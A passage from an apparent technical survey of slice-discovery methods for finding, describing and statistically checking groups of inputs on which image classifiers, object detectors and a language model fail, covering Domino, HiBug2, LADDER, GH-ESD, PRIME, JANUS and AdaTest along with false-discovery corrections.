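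Researchers have tried to generate descriptions of error groups automatically. Some methods find a cluster and then write a caption for it. Others describe every example first and then search for descriptions that correlate with failure. Still others use a language model to suggest possible failures and then check these suggestions against the images.

### Captioning a finished cluster

Domino ends by matching each cluster to a phrase, which is possible because CLIP embeds text and images in the same space. Eyuboglu and colleagues collect thousands of candidate phrases and embed them all. For each group, they average the embeddings of its members, subtract the average embedding of the group's most common class, and pick the phrase $t$ that best matches the remainder:

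$$\arg\max_t \; z_t \cdot (\bar{z}_{\text{group}} - \bar{z}_{\text{class}})$$

Subtracting the class's average embedding keeps the caption from merely naming the class. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for how much a picture looks like a stop sign and one for how snowy it is. If the missed signs average (0.9, 0.6), the phrase "stop sign", at (1, 0), scores 0.9, higher than "snow", at (0, 1), which scores 0.6. But if stop signs in general average (0.9, 0.1), subtracting that leaves (0, 0.5), so "stop sign" scores 0 and "snow" scores 0.5.

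On photographs with planted groups, Domino ranked the group's name or a synonym first for 35% of rare groups, 41% of correlation groups and 39% of groups with wrong labels. The name was in the top ten for 57%, 55% and 49%, respectively. That is a good result with thousands of candidates, but the top phrase was still a wrong name or a near miss for most groups. Planted groups are also easy to name, because researchers build them from existing annotations such as "glasses".

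For text classifiers, *Discover, Explanation, Improvement* (2022) lists the linguistic features that occur substantially more often inside a group than outside it. This method needs no captions, but someone still has to turn the list into a description.

Gao and colleagues tried Domino on ordinary ImageNet errors and got much worse results. They used two classifiers and six categories (banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle), and had Domino return five groups per category for each classifier. They then captioned the groups in two ways. The original method uses a language model to fill in templates such as "a photo of [blank] and banana", producing 250,000 candidate captions per group. The alternative runs a captioning model on every picture in the group and keeps the caption closest to the group's centre.

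Of the template captions, 61.6% were nonsensical or outside the category, including "a photo of skiing at sandal", "a photo of clown billy lemon" and "liz lemon and the batman". Gao and colleagues accepted "a photo of munitions and broom" as coherent, but couldn't find a related picture in a collection of five billion.

The captioning model did better and failed differently. Of its 60 captions, 20 (33.3%) were rejected, all of them in readable English but without any mention of the category. The model captioned one group of lemons "three oranges and an apple on a white background" and a group of brooms "three mops and a bucket against a brick wall". Because many ImageNet labels are wrong, a few of these captions may accurately describe mislabelled pictures.

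The clusters are probably as much at fault as the captions. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, and the larger classifier was wrong on about 11% of them. Domino therefore had to divide five or six errors per class among five groups, or about one error per group, and a single error has no common cause to describe. The smaller classifier made about twice as many errors, and only 7 of the 20 rejected captions came from its groups. Gao and colleagues also suspect that errors become harder to group as models improve, which would make this approach least useful on the best models.

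Captions also usually list only what is in a picture, a weakness that captioning more errors wouldn't fix. A caption for X-rays of collapsed lungs is unlikely to mention that there is no chest drain, even if the model failed because the drain was missing.

### Tagging every example first

If every image already has a description, a method can skip clustering and look directly for descriptions with high failure rates. Any group it finds then already has a name. *HiBug* (2023) uses ChatGPT to suggest attributes that might matter for a task, such as hair colour or age, and a vision-language model (one that takes images and text together) to tag the images by those attributes.

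The tags can be inconsistent. For a model that locates people's joints in photographs, *HiBug* produced an "age" attribute with the values "young", "teens" and "12", so pictures of similar people could end up in different groups. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) fixes the list of values for each attribute before tagging. It also prompts GPT for attributes of the background and the whole image, such as clutter and sharpness, because *HiBug* mostly describes the main object. To find attributes specific to a dataset, it shows GPT pairs of images from that dataset and asks for the differences.

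A single tag is often too broad to describe a bug, so the method has to try combinations, and their number grows very quickly. With $n$ attributes that each have $m$ possible tags, the number of groups defined by exactly $i$ attributes is

$$\binom{n}{i} m^i$$

For 40 attributes with four tags each, this gives:

| Attributes combined | Possible groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 160 |
| 2 | 12,480 |
| 3 | 632,320 |
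| 4 | 23,395,840 |

HiBug2 avoids most of the work of comparing every one of these with every image. Adding a tag to a group may raise or lower its failure rate, but it can never make the group larger. The search therefore starts with single tags and works up, dropping any group with fewer than 10 images and every longer combination that contains the same tags. In the invented test set, only three stop signs have stickers, so the search drops "stickers" at the first step and never checks stickers at night or stickers in snow.

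HiBug2 forms longer candidates only by merging surviving candidates that differ in one attribute. For instance, it can merge "snowy, at night" and "snowy, tilted" into "snowy, at night, tilted". At the end, it removes any group on which the model does better than on the broader group containing it, because the extra tag has only made failures less frequent.

Chen and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 115 times over the naive search for three attributes and 510 times for four. With the faster search, tagging takes over 95% of the running time, about half an hour for 10,000 images with 50 queries running in parallel. Each dataset only has to be tagged once, so testing a second model on the same images takes little time.

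Some groups are informative. A small classifier confused white teddy bears with polar bears when the teddy bears weren't holding anything. BLIP, a public vision-language model, tended to mislabel black bears as sloth bears when the picture contained a man-made object such as a zoo fence. Few people would have thought to check for that, and the tag "is man-made object presented" looked irrelevant until the search connected it with errors.

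But HiBug2 returns too many groups for anyone to read all their descriptions. Chen and colleagues counted a group as failing if the model scored at least 20 points lower on it than overall. The small classifier had 1,086 such groups among just five kinds of bear, and the smallest joint-locating model had 11,357. Many of the descriptions must refer to the same bug, since fine-tuning on white, sitting teddy bears also raised accuracy on groups that shared only one of those tags.

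Other groups are probably flukes. The small classifier was right about 78% of the time, so ten pictures picked at random would score at least 20 points below its average about 5% of the time. The search looks at so many groups that some would score this low by chance. Wrong tags add to the noise, because in a group of ten each wrongly tagged picture counts for a tenth of the average. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags barely change a group's average, which is true of large groups but not of groups this small.

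Tags also express relations badly. The tags "bicycle" and "occluded" don't distinguish a bicycle behind a person from one behind a hedge, and no obvious combination of tags means "a dumpster that looks like a truck".

### Proposing hypotheses and checking them

A sentence can express such relations, and language models can write plausible sentences about what might confuse a classifier. These sentences may be wrong, so the methods also need to check them against the images.

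Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, base the guesses on the tested classifier's own representation of each image, $\Phi(x)$. They train a projection $\pi$ that translates this representation into the space that images share with text. For one class at a time, they then subtract the average of the misclassified images from the average of the correctly classified ones:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(\Phi(x)) \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[\pi(\Phi(x)) \mid \text{wrong}]$$

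This difference points towards whatever the successes have and the failures lack. The method retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences closest to it from a collection of captions or radiology reports. For collapsed lungs, many of the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes (the drains that doctors insert), and for land birds they mentioned bamboo forests. GPT-4o uses these sentences to propose attributes that the classifier may depend on. Because the method starts from the successes, it can find that failures are associated with a missing chest tube, which captions of the failures would probably not mention.

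To check a hypothesis that an attribute affects a classifier's accuracy, LADDER scores how well each image matches sentences about that attribute, then compares accuracy on high-scoring and low-scoring images. The classifier was right on 97.3% of water birds that were flying and 68.6% of those that weren't. On images of collapsed lungs, accuracy was about 98% for those with chest tubes and 31% for those without.

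The second gap is probably exaggerated. LADDER's scores come from the same representation the classifier uses to reach its answer, and the sentences were chosen because they match the difference between the classifier's successes and failures. The classifier will therefore tend to get low-scoring images wrong, whether or not they show a tube. Elsewhere, Ghosh and colleagues report that the same kind of classifier scores 60.3% on collapsed-lung patients without tubes, almost twice the 31%. The two figures may differ in other ways too, but even the 60.3%, which doesn't depend on LADDER's scores, indicates a serious bug.

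LADDER can also use information that isn't visible in the images. Given patient records for a mammogram classifier, GPT-4o suggested age as a factor, and the classifier's accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients over 70 and the rest. These groups came from recorded ages, so the gap doesn't have the same circularity. But LADDER does need good text. On photographs, machine-written descriptions worked about as well as its usual captions, but on chest X-rays, real radiology reports gave better results.

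GH-ESD, which Zhang and colleagues first posted as *SliceLens* (2025), works on object detectors, which can miss just one of ten cars in a photograph. A language model generates some of its hypotheses by reading a short description of the task and listing likely difficulties, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". For the others, a vision-language model captions regions of sample images, and the language model turns recurring details into hypotheses.

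The vision-language model then checks each hypothesis on each object by answering yes or no. GH-ESD doesn't use the answer itself but the model's internal scores for the two words, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$:

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The result ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the object fits. In one test, having the model write a number instead was about half as accurate. GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if errors become more likely as $c$ rises.

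The check is easy to pass. GH-ESD sorts the objects by $c$, fits a line within each of a series of overlapping windows, and requires the steepest slope to exceed 0.2. A window may contain as few as five objects. If their values of $c$ run evenly from 0.90 to 0.98 and the model fails only on the object with the highest value, the slope is 10, fifty times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring a strong, statistically significant rank correlation. This performed about equally well (0.78 against 0.77 on a score that combines precision and recall) and seems the safer choice.

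To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues had three experienced researchers study the errors of several detectors and define 21 failing groups. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these groups and to 21 more for a related task. HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations of tags. Of these, 36% matched one of the experts' groups, and together they covered 71% of those groups. GH-ESD returned 102 hypotheses, which leaves a person far less to read. Of these, 74% matched an expert group, and together they covered 90% of the groups.

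Some of GH-ESD's lead may be an artefact. The experts described their groups in sentences, as GH-ESD does with its hypotheses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote those hypotheses and judged whether two descriptions matched. GH-ESD's lead was smaller in a comparison that doesn't depend on wording. Among the ten objects that best fitted each description, 73% belonged to the matching expert group for GH-ESD and 63% for HiBug2. Among the top five, the two were nearly equal when HiBug2 also used Gemini (78% and 77%).

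### Descriptions from outside the model

Most of these descriptions come from a captioner, a tagger or a language model that has no access to how the tested model reached its answer. Konforti and colleagues object that such explanations therefore only approximate the source of the error and may get it wrong. Even an accurate caption can miss the cause, as Gao and colleagues suspected in the example of the woman holding a broom.

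Their own remedy, CB-SLICE, requires a model that computes its answers from named concepts. LADDER is less restrictive because it starts from an ordinary classifier's representation. But it turns that representation into words using a projection, a collection of captions and GPT-4o, any of which can introduce something the classifier never used.

It is also unclear how much it helps to use the model's own representation. In Domino's tests, a classifier's own representation worked nearly as well as embeddings from other models only for planted correlations. All six of LADDER's main datasets involve a shortcut, a superficial cue such as a chest tube that a model relies on instead of the property that matters, and a model's representation should be most informative in such cases.

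Zhang and colleagues report results for both kinds of method on three sets of photographs with known shortcuts. In NICO++, the training pictures link categories such as birds or plants to settings such as grass or dim light, at three strengths. The figures again show the share of the ten most typical members that belong to the known group.

| Method | Source of the descriptions | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ (weakest to strongest link) |
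|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Outside | 100% | 90% | 24%, 25%, 27% |
| LADDER | Classifier's representation | 86% | 85% | 32%, 52%, 54% |
| GH-ESD | Outside | 100% | 100% | 64%, 66%, 69% |

Zhang and colleagues copied most of the rival figures from earlier papers, and Domino scored only 62% and 64% on Waterbirds and CelebA when Konforti and colleagues ran it, so the first two columns are weak evidence for comparing the methods. On NICO++, Zhang and colleagues ran LADDER themselves, and GH-ESD led it by 32 points when the link was weakest and by 14 and 15 points at the other two strengths. This suggests that a method can find failing groups without looking inside the model, although the score measures only which pictures are in a group, not whether the words give the cause of the errors.

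Outside descriptions may do well on detectors because they describe what makes objects hard to detect in general. When GH-ESD used only the hypotheses that the language model wrote from its task description, before seeing any images, it still scored 62%, compared with 73% for the full method. Most of its success therefore came from general knowledge about what makes detection hard. Chen and colleagues compared the worst tenth of HiBug2's groups across models and found that the overlap averaged 86% among four detectors but only 31% among three classifiers. If detectors mostly fail on the same difficult pictures, a general description of difficulty will fit nearly all detectors. Classifiers' failures seem to depend more on what each one learned from its training data, so the objection is stronger for classifiers.

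A description can be useful without giving the cause. If BLIP reliably makes errors on pictures of black bears near fences, an engineer can collect more such pictures and warn users about photographs taken at zoos. The cause matters when choosing a repair. The fence itself might produce the error, or zoo photographs might show bears in unusual poses, in which case adding fences to the training data wouldn't help. HiBug2, LADDER and GH-ESD all look for properties that correlate with errors. Telling the two explanations apart would take pairs of pictures that differ only in the fence, and none of these methods makes such pairs.

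## Whether a described group is a real bug

Suppose a method has grouped some of a model's errors and somebody has described the group as "stop signs in snow". It is natural to conclude that the model has a bug with snowy stop signs. That conclusion rests on a short argument:

1. These errors resemble each other.
2. They fit a description.
3. Therefore, the model often fails on inputs that fit the description.

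The third statement doesn't follow from the other two. In the invented test set, for example, "taken at night" fits most of the errors, but the model is right about most of the night photographs.

Slice discovery methods look for errors, so the groups they return aren't fair samples of everything that fits the description. A group's error rate can therefore overstate how often the model fails on such inputs. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If a method returns only the other 10%, every picture in the group shows a zebra with people, and the model gets every one wrong. A user would think that the model always fails on such pictures, when it usually succeeds.

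One way to avoid this is to tag every picture first, as HiBug2 does, and measure accuracy on all the pictures that share certain tags, including those the model got right. Using this approach, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) found in *PRIME* that one classifier recognised 82% of foxes but only 48% of foxes standing in dry grass. If the errors are grouped before the group is described, someone has to collect new examples that match the description and count the failures. The description is correct if the model fails on these examples more often than usual.

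### How often people's descriptions are correct

Johnson and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had checked whether slice discovery methods lead people to correct descriptions. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet-18, to name the objects in everyday photographs. For each of five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four groups from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four made up of randomly chosen errors, 60 groups in all.

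Fifteen computer science students with some background in machine learning each looked at 12 groups, without knowing where any group came from. For each group, they saw 20 pictures, wrote a description of where the model fails, and marked the pictures that fitted it. They wrote 180 descriptions in total, three for each group.

To check each description, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the same object by how well they matched the description, then checked the top 80 by hand. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matches was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photographs of the object.

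| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Standard error (points) | Pictures that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 | 12.9 |

Domino's lead over random errors is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0007), but PlaneSpot's could easily be (p = 0.38). The difference between Domino and PlaneSpot falls just short of the usual cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.059). So Domino did help people, but about a quarter of the descriptions of its groups were wrong by this standard, as were half of those for PlaneSpot. Some of these wrong descriptions may still describe smaller bugs, since a gap of 15 points also counted as incorrect.

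The percentages also depend on how the researchers chose the photographs. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical pictures highest. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the pictures that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli pictures. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared one set of CLIP's choices with another. When they compared the matching photographs with all the pictures of the object, 37% of all descriptions were correct, down from 51%. In a third version, they ranked pictures by how much better they matched the description than the object's name alone. This selected more pictures that actually matched, but also harder ones, and 68% of the descriptions were correct.

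Domino's score ranged from 53% to 89% across the three versions, but Domino always came first and random errors always came last. Any particular rate of correct descriptions is therefore less certain than the finding that Domino's groups are more useful than random errors. The photographs also seem to have come from the test set that Domino and PlaneSpot had searched, which would make this an easier check than one on newly collected photographs.

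### Coherent groups with wrong descriptions

Many earlier papers judged a method by how coherent its groups were, assuming that a group with a clear theme is a bug. Johnson and colleagues tested this assumption by counting how many of the 20 pictures fitted each student's description. For the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, the count had almost no relation to whether the description was correct (rank correlation 0.06) or to the size of the accuracy gap (0.08). Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of these groups.

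The correlation stayed below 0.1 in all three versions of the check. The study had fewer than 90 descriptions and at most 40 photographs to check each one, so it could have missed a weak relation, though probably not a strong one. A correlation this low is possible because a method that searches for errors can find a coherent set of them inside a group that the model mostly gets right, as in the zebra example.

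The second step of the argument also has a problem, because the same pictures can fit several descriptions. All three students wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, including a group that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they wrote three different descriptions. These figures may overstate the agreement, since two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were.

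A group of errors can fit several descriptions, each with its own failure rate. A set of missed stop signs might fit "covered in snow", "photographed in winter" and "on a country road", and perhaps only the first is a bug. When people disagree about how to describe a group, it makes sense to test all their descriptions rather than vote on one.

### Domino's captions on new photographs

Gao and colleagues ran a stricter check with photographs from outside the test set. They compared Domino's captions for six ImageNet categories with as many groups that people had found using AdaVision, a tool for searching a huge collection of photographs for a model's failures. For each group, the researchers searched the collection using the group's description and labelled the first 50 photographs that matched it, leaving out any that AdaVision's users had already seen.

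The table shows how often two classifiers named an object that wasn't in the picture. ViT-H/14 is the large classifier from the broom case, and ResNet-50 is an older and weaker one.

| Photographs | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic ("a photo of a banana") | 1.33% | 15.7% |
| Domino, captions from templates | 8.6% | 20.44% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.33% | 25.45% |
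| Groups that people found with AdaVision | 28.47% | 56.93% |
| ImageNet validation images | 11.47% | 23.67% |

ViT-H/14 failed less often on images for both sets of Domino captions than on ordinary ImageNet images, but the generic photographs are the fairer baseline, as in the broom case. Its failure rate for the Domino captions was about six times its rate on the generic photographs, but only 6 or 7 percentage points higher. For the AdaVision groups, it was 27 points higher.

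The comparison favoured Domino in one way, because Gao and colleagues left out the captions they had rejected as incoherent. But AdaVision's users had searched the same collection that supplied the new photographs, so their groups might have reflected some peculiarity of that collection. This advantage for AdaVision doesn't seem to explain much of the result. When the researchers took photographs for the same groups from Google's image search, ViT-H/14 still failed on 23.3% of them. The groups also transferred to ResNet-50, although nobody had searched for that model's failures.

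### Why Domino does well in one study and badly in the other

In one study, 73% of the descriptions of Domino's groups were correct, while in the other its captions identified almost no failures. The most obvious difference is that students described Domino's pictures in the first study and software captioned them in the second. A person can notice that an object is small or half hidden, but a software caption usually just lists what is in the picture.

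The models also differed in how many errors they made. Johnson and colleagues used ResNet-18, which missed between 17% and 42% of the objects in the five classes, and they set aside three quarters of their photographs for testing, so Domino had plenty of errors to group. Gao and colleagues used ViT-H/14, which made very few. When they used the error weight of 10 from Domino's original experiments, the groups contained no errors, so they had to raise the weight to 40.

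Finally, one study reports the share of descriptions that pass a 20-point threshold, while the other reports an average failure rate. A group would need a failure rate of at least 21.3% on ViT-H/14 to pass that threshold, with the generic photographs as the baseline. The average for the AdaVision groups would pass. Domino's captions averaged 7% to 9%, so most of them would presumably fall short, though one or two could still describe real bugs.

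Neither study varied these factors separately, so we can't say how much each one matters. It would help to have people describe Domino's groups for a strong model and then test their descriptions on new photographs. Until someone does this, the 73% applies to human descriptions of a fairly weak model's errors, and we shouldn't assume it holds for automatic captions or stronger models.

### How a long list produces false bugs

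Measuring the failure rate on everything that fits a description solves the zebra problem. It doesn't solve a second problem, luck, which probably accounts for some of the many groups that HiBug2 returned. Suppose a model fails on 10% of all inputs, and someone draws 20 inputs at random. The probability that the model fails on six or more of them is

$$P(X \ge 6) = \sum_{k=6}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{20-k} \approx 1.1\%$$

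Six errors out of 20 is a failure rate of 30%, which is 20 points above the average and would meet the threshold in the students' study. For one group chosen in advance, a 1.1% risk of a false alarm is small. But if a method examines 1,000 groups that have nothing to do with the model's errors, about 11 of them will look like bugs, each with a readable description and a correctly calculated failure rate.

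Automatic searches examine far more groups than that. PRIME considers combinations of up to four tags, so a class with about 100 tags has around four million combinations. Rezaei and colleagues reduce the risk of flukes by requiring at least 30 images per group and, in one of their searches, a drop in accuracy of at least 30 points. For a class like the foxes, a random set of 30 images would show such a drop only about once in 15,000 tries, and most of the four million combinations match too few images to count. A search this large could still turn up some flukes, so the researchers checked their groups again on unseen images. The drops in accuracy generally recurred, and did so more reliably when the original thresholds were stricter.

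Tests with planted bugs can make this risk look smaller than it is. In the pictures of coloured shapes, only 2% of PlaneSpot's groups and 7% of Domino's were false, but the networks tested made hardly any stray errors that a method could mistake for a pattern. Plumb and colleagues note that nobody can calculate the share of false groups for an ordinary model, because that requires a complete list of the model's real bugs.

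### Fresh data and statistical corrections

The simplest protection is to test each promising group again on fresh data. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 groups are real bugs with a failure rate of 40%, and the other 990 have the ordinary failure rate of 10%. The table shows how many groups of each kind would pass each of three rules on average.

| Rule | Real bugs kept, out of 10 | False bugs kept, out of 990 |
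|---|---|---|
| At least 6 errors among 20 examples | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| The same, then at least 6 errors among 20 fresh examples | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 10%, first 20 examples only | 5.8 | 0.4 |

More than half of the reported bugs would be false without a second check on fresh examples. This check removes nearly all the false bugs and keeps most of the real ones, and it requires fresh examples only for the 20 or so groups that passed the first test.

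The third rule uses a statistical correction instead of new data. It begins with a p-value for each group, which here is the probability of seeing at least that many errors if the group failed at the ordinary rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all $L$ groups from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $r$ for which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{q\,r}{L}$$

The procedure then accepts the first $r$ groups, and $q$ limits the expected share of false bugs among them. In the example, $q$ is 0.10 and $L$ is 1,000. A group with eight errors has a p-value of about 0.0004. About six groups have at least eight errors, and they are accepted because their p-values are below the limit of 0.0006 for rank six. A group with seven errors has a p-value of 0.0024 and would be accepted only if at least 24 groups had seven or more errors. The procedure therefore requires eight errors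 and misses a few real bugs that have fewer.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a tool that searches tables of data such as census records and corrects for this kind of luck. The paper points out that even eight tests at the usual 5% level have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. Slice Finder tests groups one after another, so it uses a correction called alpha-investing, which gives the search a budget for the risk of false alarms. Each test uses some of the budget, and each discovery adds some back. The tool also requires a minimum effect size, because in a very large group even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

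Groups that share members, such as "white teddy bears" and "sitting teddy bears", complicate these corrections because one unlucky set of errors can make several groups look bad. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) shows that, with enough data, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate within its limit when groups overlap, provided each outcome has only two possible values, such as right and wrong. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the same procedure but calculates the p-values differently.

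In work on images, Zhang and colleagues report that the rank-correlation version of GH-ESD remained stable when they added the correction. Their standard version rejected some plausible descriptions, including "very distant cars", for which errors didn't rise consistently as images fitted the description better.

If a method builds a group out of errors, correcting for multiple tests can't make the group's p-value valid. Against an error rate of 10%, a group of twenty misclassified pictures of zebras with people would have a p-value of $0.1^{20}$, which would stay significant after any correction, even if the model is right on 90% of such pictures. When the possible groups are unlimited, Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data and using one part to discover groups and the other to test them. This also works for groups from Domino if someone applies the group's description to the second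 part and counts every example that fits.

### Decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, June 2026) describes JANUS, a method that estimates the effect of luck by creating deliberately meaningless properties. JANUS starts with a list of yes-or-no properties of test questions, such as "the question is long". For each property, it calculates the failure rate on questions with the property minus the rate on questions without it. It then makes decoys by shuffling the yes and no labels among the questions. A decoy has as many yes labels as the real property, but they are attached to random questions, so any difference in failure rates is due to chance.

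JANUS uses the decoys to choose how large a difference must be before a property is worth a second look. If there are $L$ real properties and $K$ decoys, and $R$ real properties and $D$ decoys reach a given threshold, the estimated share of false findings is

$$\frac{(L/K)\, D}{\max(1, R)}$$

The procedure picks the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It then checks the surviving properties on held-out questions, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

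Repantis and colleagues tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. They wrote 160 questions that required the model to find a code in a set of linked tables, and deliberately made some harder by requiring three lookups instead of one. The model failed on 65% of the three-lookup questions and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five were versions of the three-lookup pattern, such as three lookups combined with an indirect question. The sixth was that the model did better when the relevant rows came near the end of the tables.

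JANUS confirmed none of the properties it tested on samples from two public benchmarks. It tested seven on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, and 41 on LongBench v2, whose questions are about long documents. An ordinary search of the same results with SliceLine returned groups that looked worth pursuing, including one on LongBench v2 with a failure rate of 93%.

A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows how much a difference can shrink on new data. Of 34 properties, 20 showed a difference of at least 10 points in the first half of the questions. Only one of these, a high density of names in the text, beat 95% of the decoys. In the first half, the model failed 36 points less often on questions with this property, but in the held-out half the difference was 5 points. The property may still have a small effect, but most of the 36-point difference was probably luck.

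Decoys did no better than an existing statistical method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With the same 10% limit and the same held-out check, Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six properties on the tables and none on the benchmarks. It also raised fewer false alarms. To measure these, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times so that no property could have a real connection with them. With the LongBench v2 properties, JANUS selected at least one false property in 23.0% of the runs, and one survived the held-out check in 8.5%. The figures for Benjamini–Hochberg were 4.6% and 1.4%.

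The main reason is probably that 100 decoys are too few. If no decoy reaches a threshold, the estimated share of false findings is zero, so a property passes automatically if its difference is larger than every decoy's. When 41 meaningless properties are tested against 100 decoys, one of the 41 will have the largest difference about 29% of the time (41 out of 141). Using 1,000 decoys cut false selections to about 10% of runs. Shuffling labels takes very little compute, so there is little reason to use only 100.

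Missed bugs are the more serious limitation. In simulations with samples of these sizes, Repantis and colleagues planted one property that raised the failure rate by 5 to 15 points, and JANUS confirmed it less than 10% of the time. JANUS reached an 80% chance of confirming the property only when the difference was about 36 points for the two larger samples and 46 for LongBench v2. The empty results on the two benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the model has no moderate bugs there. More questions would help JANUS confirm differences well above 10 points but not smaller ones, which the held-out check rejects regardless of sample size. The crayfish in a net, with a gap of 5.4 points, would almost certainly fail that check.

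## Searching for errors outside the test set

Checking a described group of errors properly requires fresh examples, and a fixed test set soon runs out of them. The shortage gets worse as models improve. The strongest classifier that Gao and colleagues tested made only five or six errors per class on ImageNet.

A test set may contain no examples of a rare condition. If a condition affects one photograph in 10,000, it will appear about five times in the 50,000 validation images, and a class with 50 images has only a 0.5% chance of including it. To collect ten photographs of stop signs with the condition, someone would have to look through about 100,000 photographs of stop signs.

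One small step beyond the test set is to predict which other groups will fail. In HiBug2, Chen and colleagues do this by taking a group that the model fails on and replacing one of its tags with the most similar tag for the same attribute, as measured by CLIP. For example, if the model fails on white teddy bears, this method might predict that it also fails on cream ones. In a second method, GPT proposes combinations of tags from general knowledge, without any information about the model. On the groups predicted by substitution, performance was 7.6% lower than overall for an image classifier and 64.6% lower for an object detector. For GPT's predictions, the drops were 18.4% and 18.0%. These are averages, so they don't show how many of the predictions were right. Both methods can also only recombine existing tags. To search more widely, people need a source of new inputs, such as an image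 generator, a language model or a very large collection of photographs.

### Generating pictures of a class

The bug with crayfish in nets came from a search that starts without any photographs. Wiles and colleagues used Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, to make pictures and Flamingo, a model from DeepMind, to caption them. They tested the classifier ResNet-50. For flies, the search went as follows:

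1. Imagen generates many pictures from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The share that the classifier gets wrong is the baseline failure rate. Confusions between close relatives don't count.
2. The program sorts the misclassified pictures by the wrong label, such as "bee", and clusters the ones that look alike.
3. Flamingo captions the pictures in a cluster, and the program combines the sentences that fit the cluster best. Every caption has to begin with the original prompt, so it always names the class. One caption added that the fly was in focus on a yellow flower, against a blurred green background.
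4. Imagen generates new pictures from the caption, and the program compares the classifier's failure rate on them with the baseline.
5. To shorten the caption, the program tries each added sentence on its own and then drops adjectives. For flies, this left "it is on a flower".

The fourth step gives a real failure rate for the description, because the new pictures include ones the classifier gets right. A bad cluster may make the search miss a bug, but it can't produce a false one unless its caption happens to raise the failure rate.

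| Class | Added description | Failure rate | Mistaken for | Rate of that mistake | Increase in that mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | The background is green | 0.11% to 0.64% | Snow leopard | 0.00022% to 0.0032% | 14 times |
| Fly | It is on a flower | 0.48% to 4.11% | Bee | 0.0014% to 0.72% | 497 times |
| Crayfish | It is in a net | 0.93% to 6.31% | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% to 1.73% | 3,721 times |

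The figure of 497 is large mainly because the classifier almost never mistook an ordinary generated fly for a bee. Wiles and colleagues kept generating pictures until they had 20 such mistakes, which took about 1.4 million pictures of ordinary flies but only 2,800 of flies on flowers. With only 20 mistakes in each set, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 270 to 920. The classifier called fewer than 1% of the flies bees even when they were on flowers. The ninefold rise in all failures is a better measure of how much the flower matters. The researchers chose the three wrong labels by hand, so these examples don't show which bugs the search would have found without guidance.

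A bug found this way might be specific to Imagen, so Wiles and colleagues also made 30 pictures per prompt with another generator, DALL·E 2. The classifier mistook nine of the 30 flies on flowers for bees but none of the plain flies, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, it labelled only 18 of the 30 plain flies from DALL·E 2 correctly, though it had failed on fewer than 1% of Imagen's. The stricter scoring explains part of this gap, but failure rates on generated pictures clearly depend on the generator.

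The check on real photographs was just as small. Wiles and colleagues took 30 images per query from Google's image search. The number misclassified as bees rose from zero for "fly" to two for "fly on flower", and the number misclassified as chainlink fences rose from zero for "crayfish" to four for "crayfish in net". The fly result is weak evidence, because if flowers made no difference, both errors would still fall among the flower pictures about a quarter of the time. The crayfish result is stronger, because all four errors would fall among the net pictures by chance about 6% of the time.

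The same method can produce large numbers of failures. Wiles and colleagues captioned the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, generated up to 1,000 pictures from each caption and kept 12,332 that their classifier got wrong. A second classifier of the same design, trained from a different random start, failed on 78% of them. Three models pretrained on a larger dataset failed on 39% to 53%. Most of these failures therefore aren't specific to one training run, though better training prevents many of them.

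### Letting a language model write the tests

For text classifiers, a language model can write new inputs directly. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, in which GPT-3 writes tests and a person decides which ones are valid. A test is an input and an expectation about the answer. For example, a classifier that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative shouldn't call "I am a racial minority" negative.

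The person begins with a topic and a few tests, which the model may pass. AdaTest puts seven tests from the topic into a prompt, chosen partly for variety and partly for how badly the model does on them. The worst failures tend to go near the end, where they most influence what GPT-3 writes. GPT-3 then proposes between 25 and 150 new tests. AdaTest runs them through the tested model, gives each a failure score (such as the model's confidence in the wrong answer), and lists the highest scores first.

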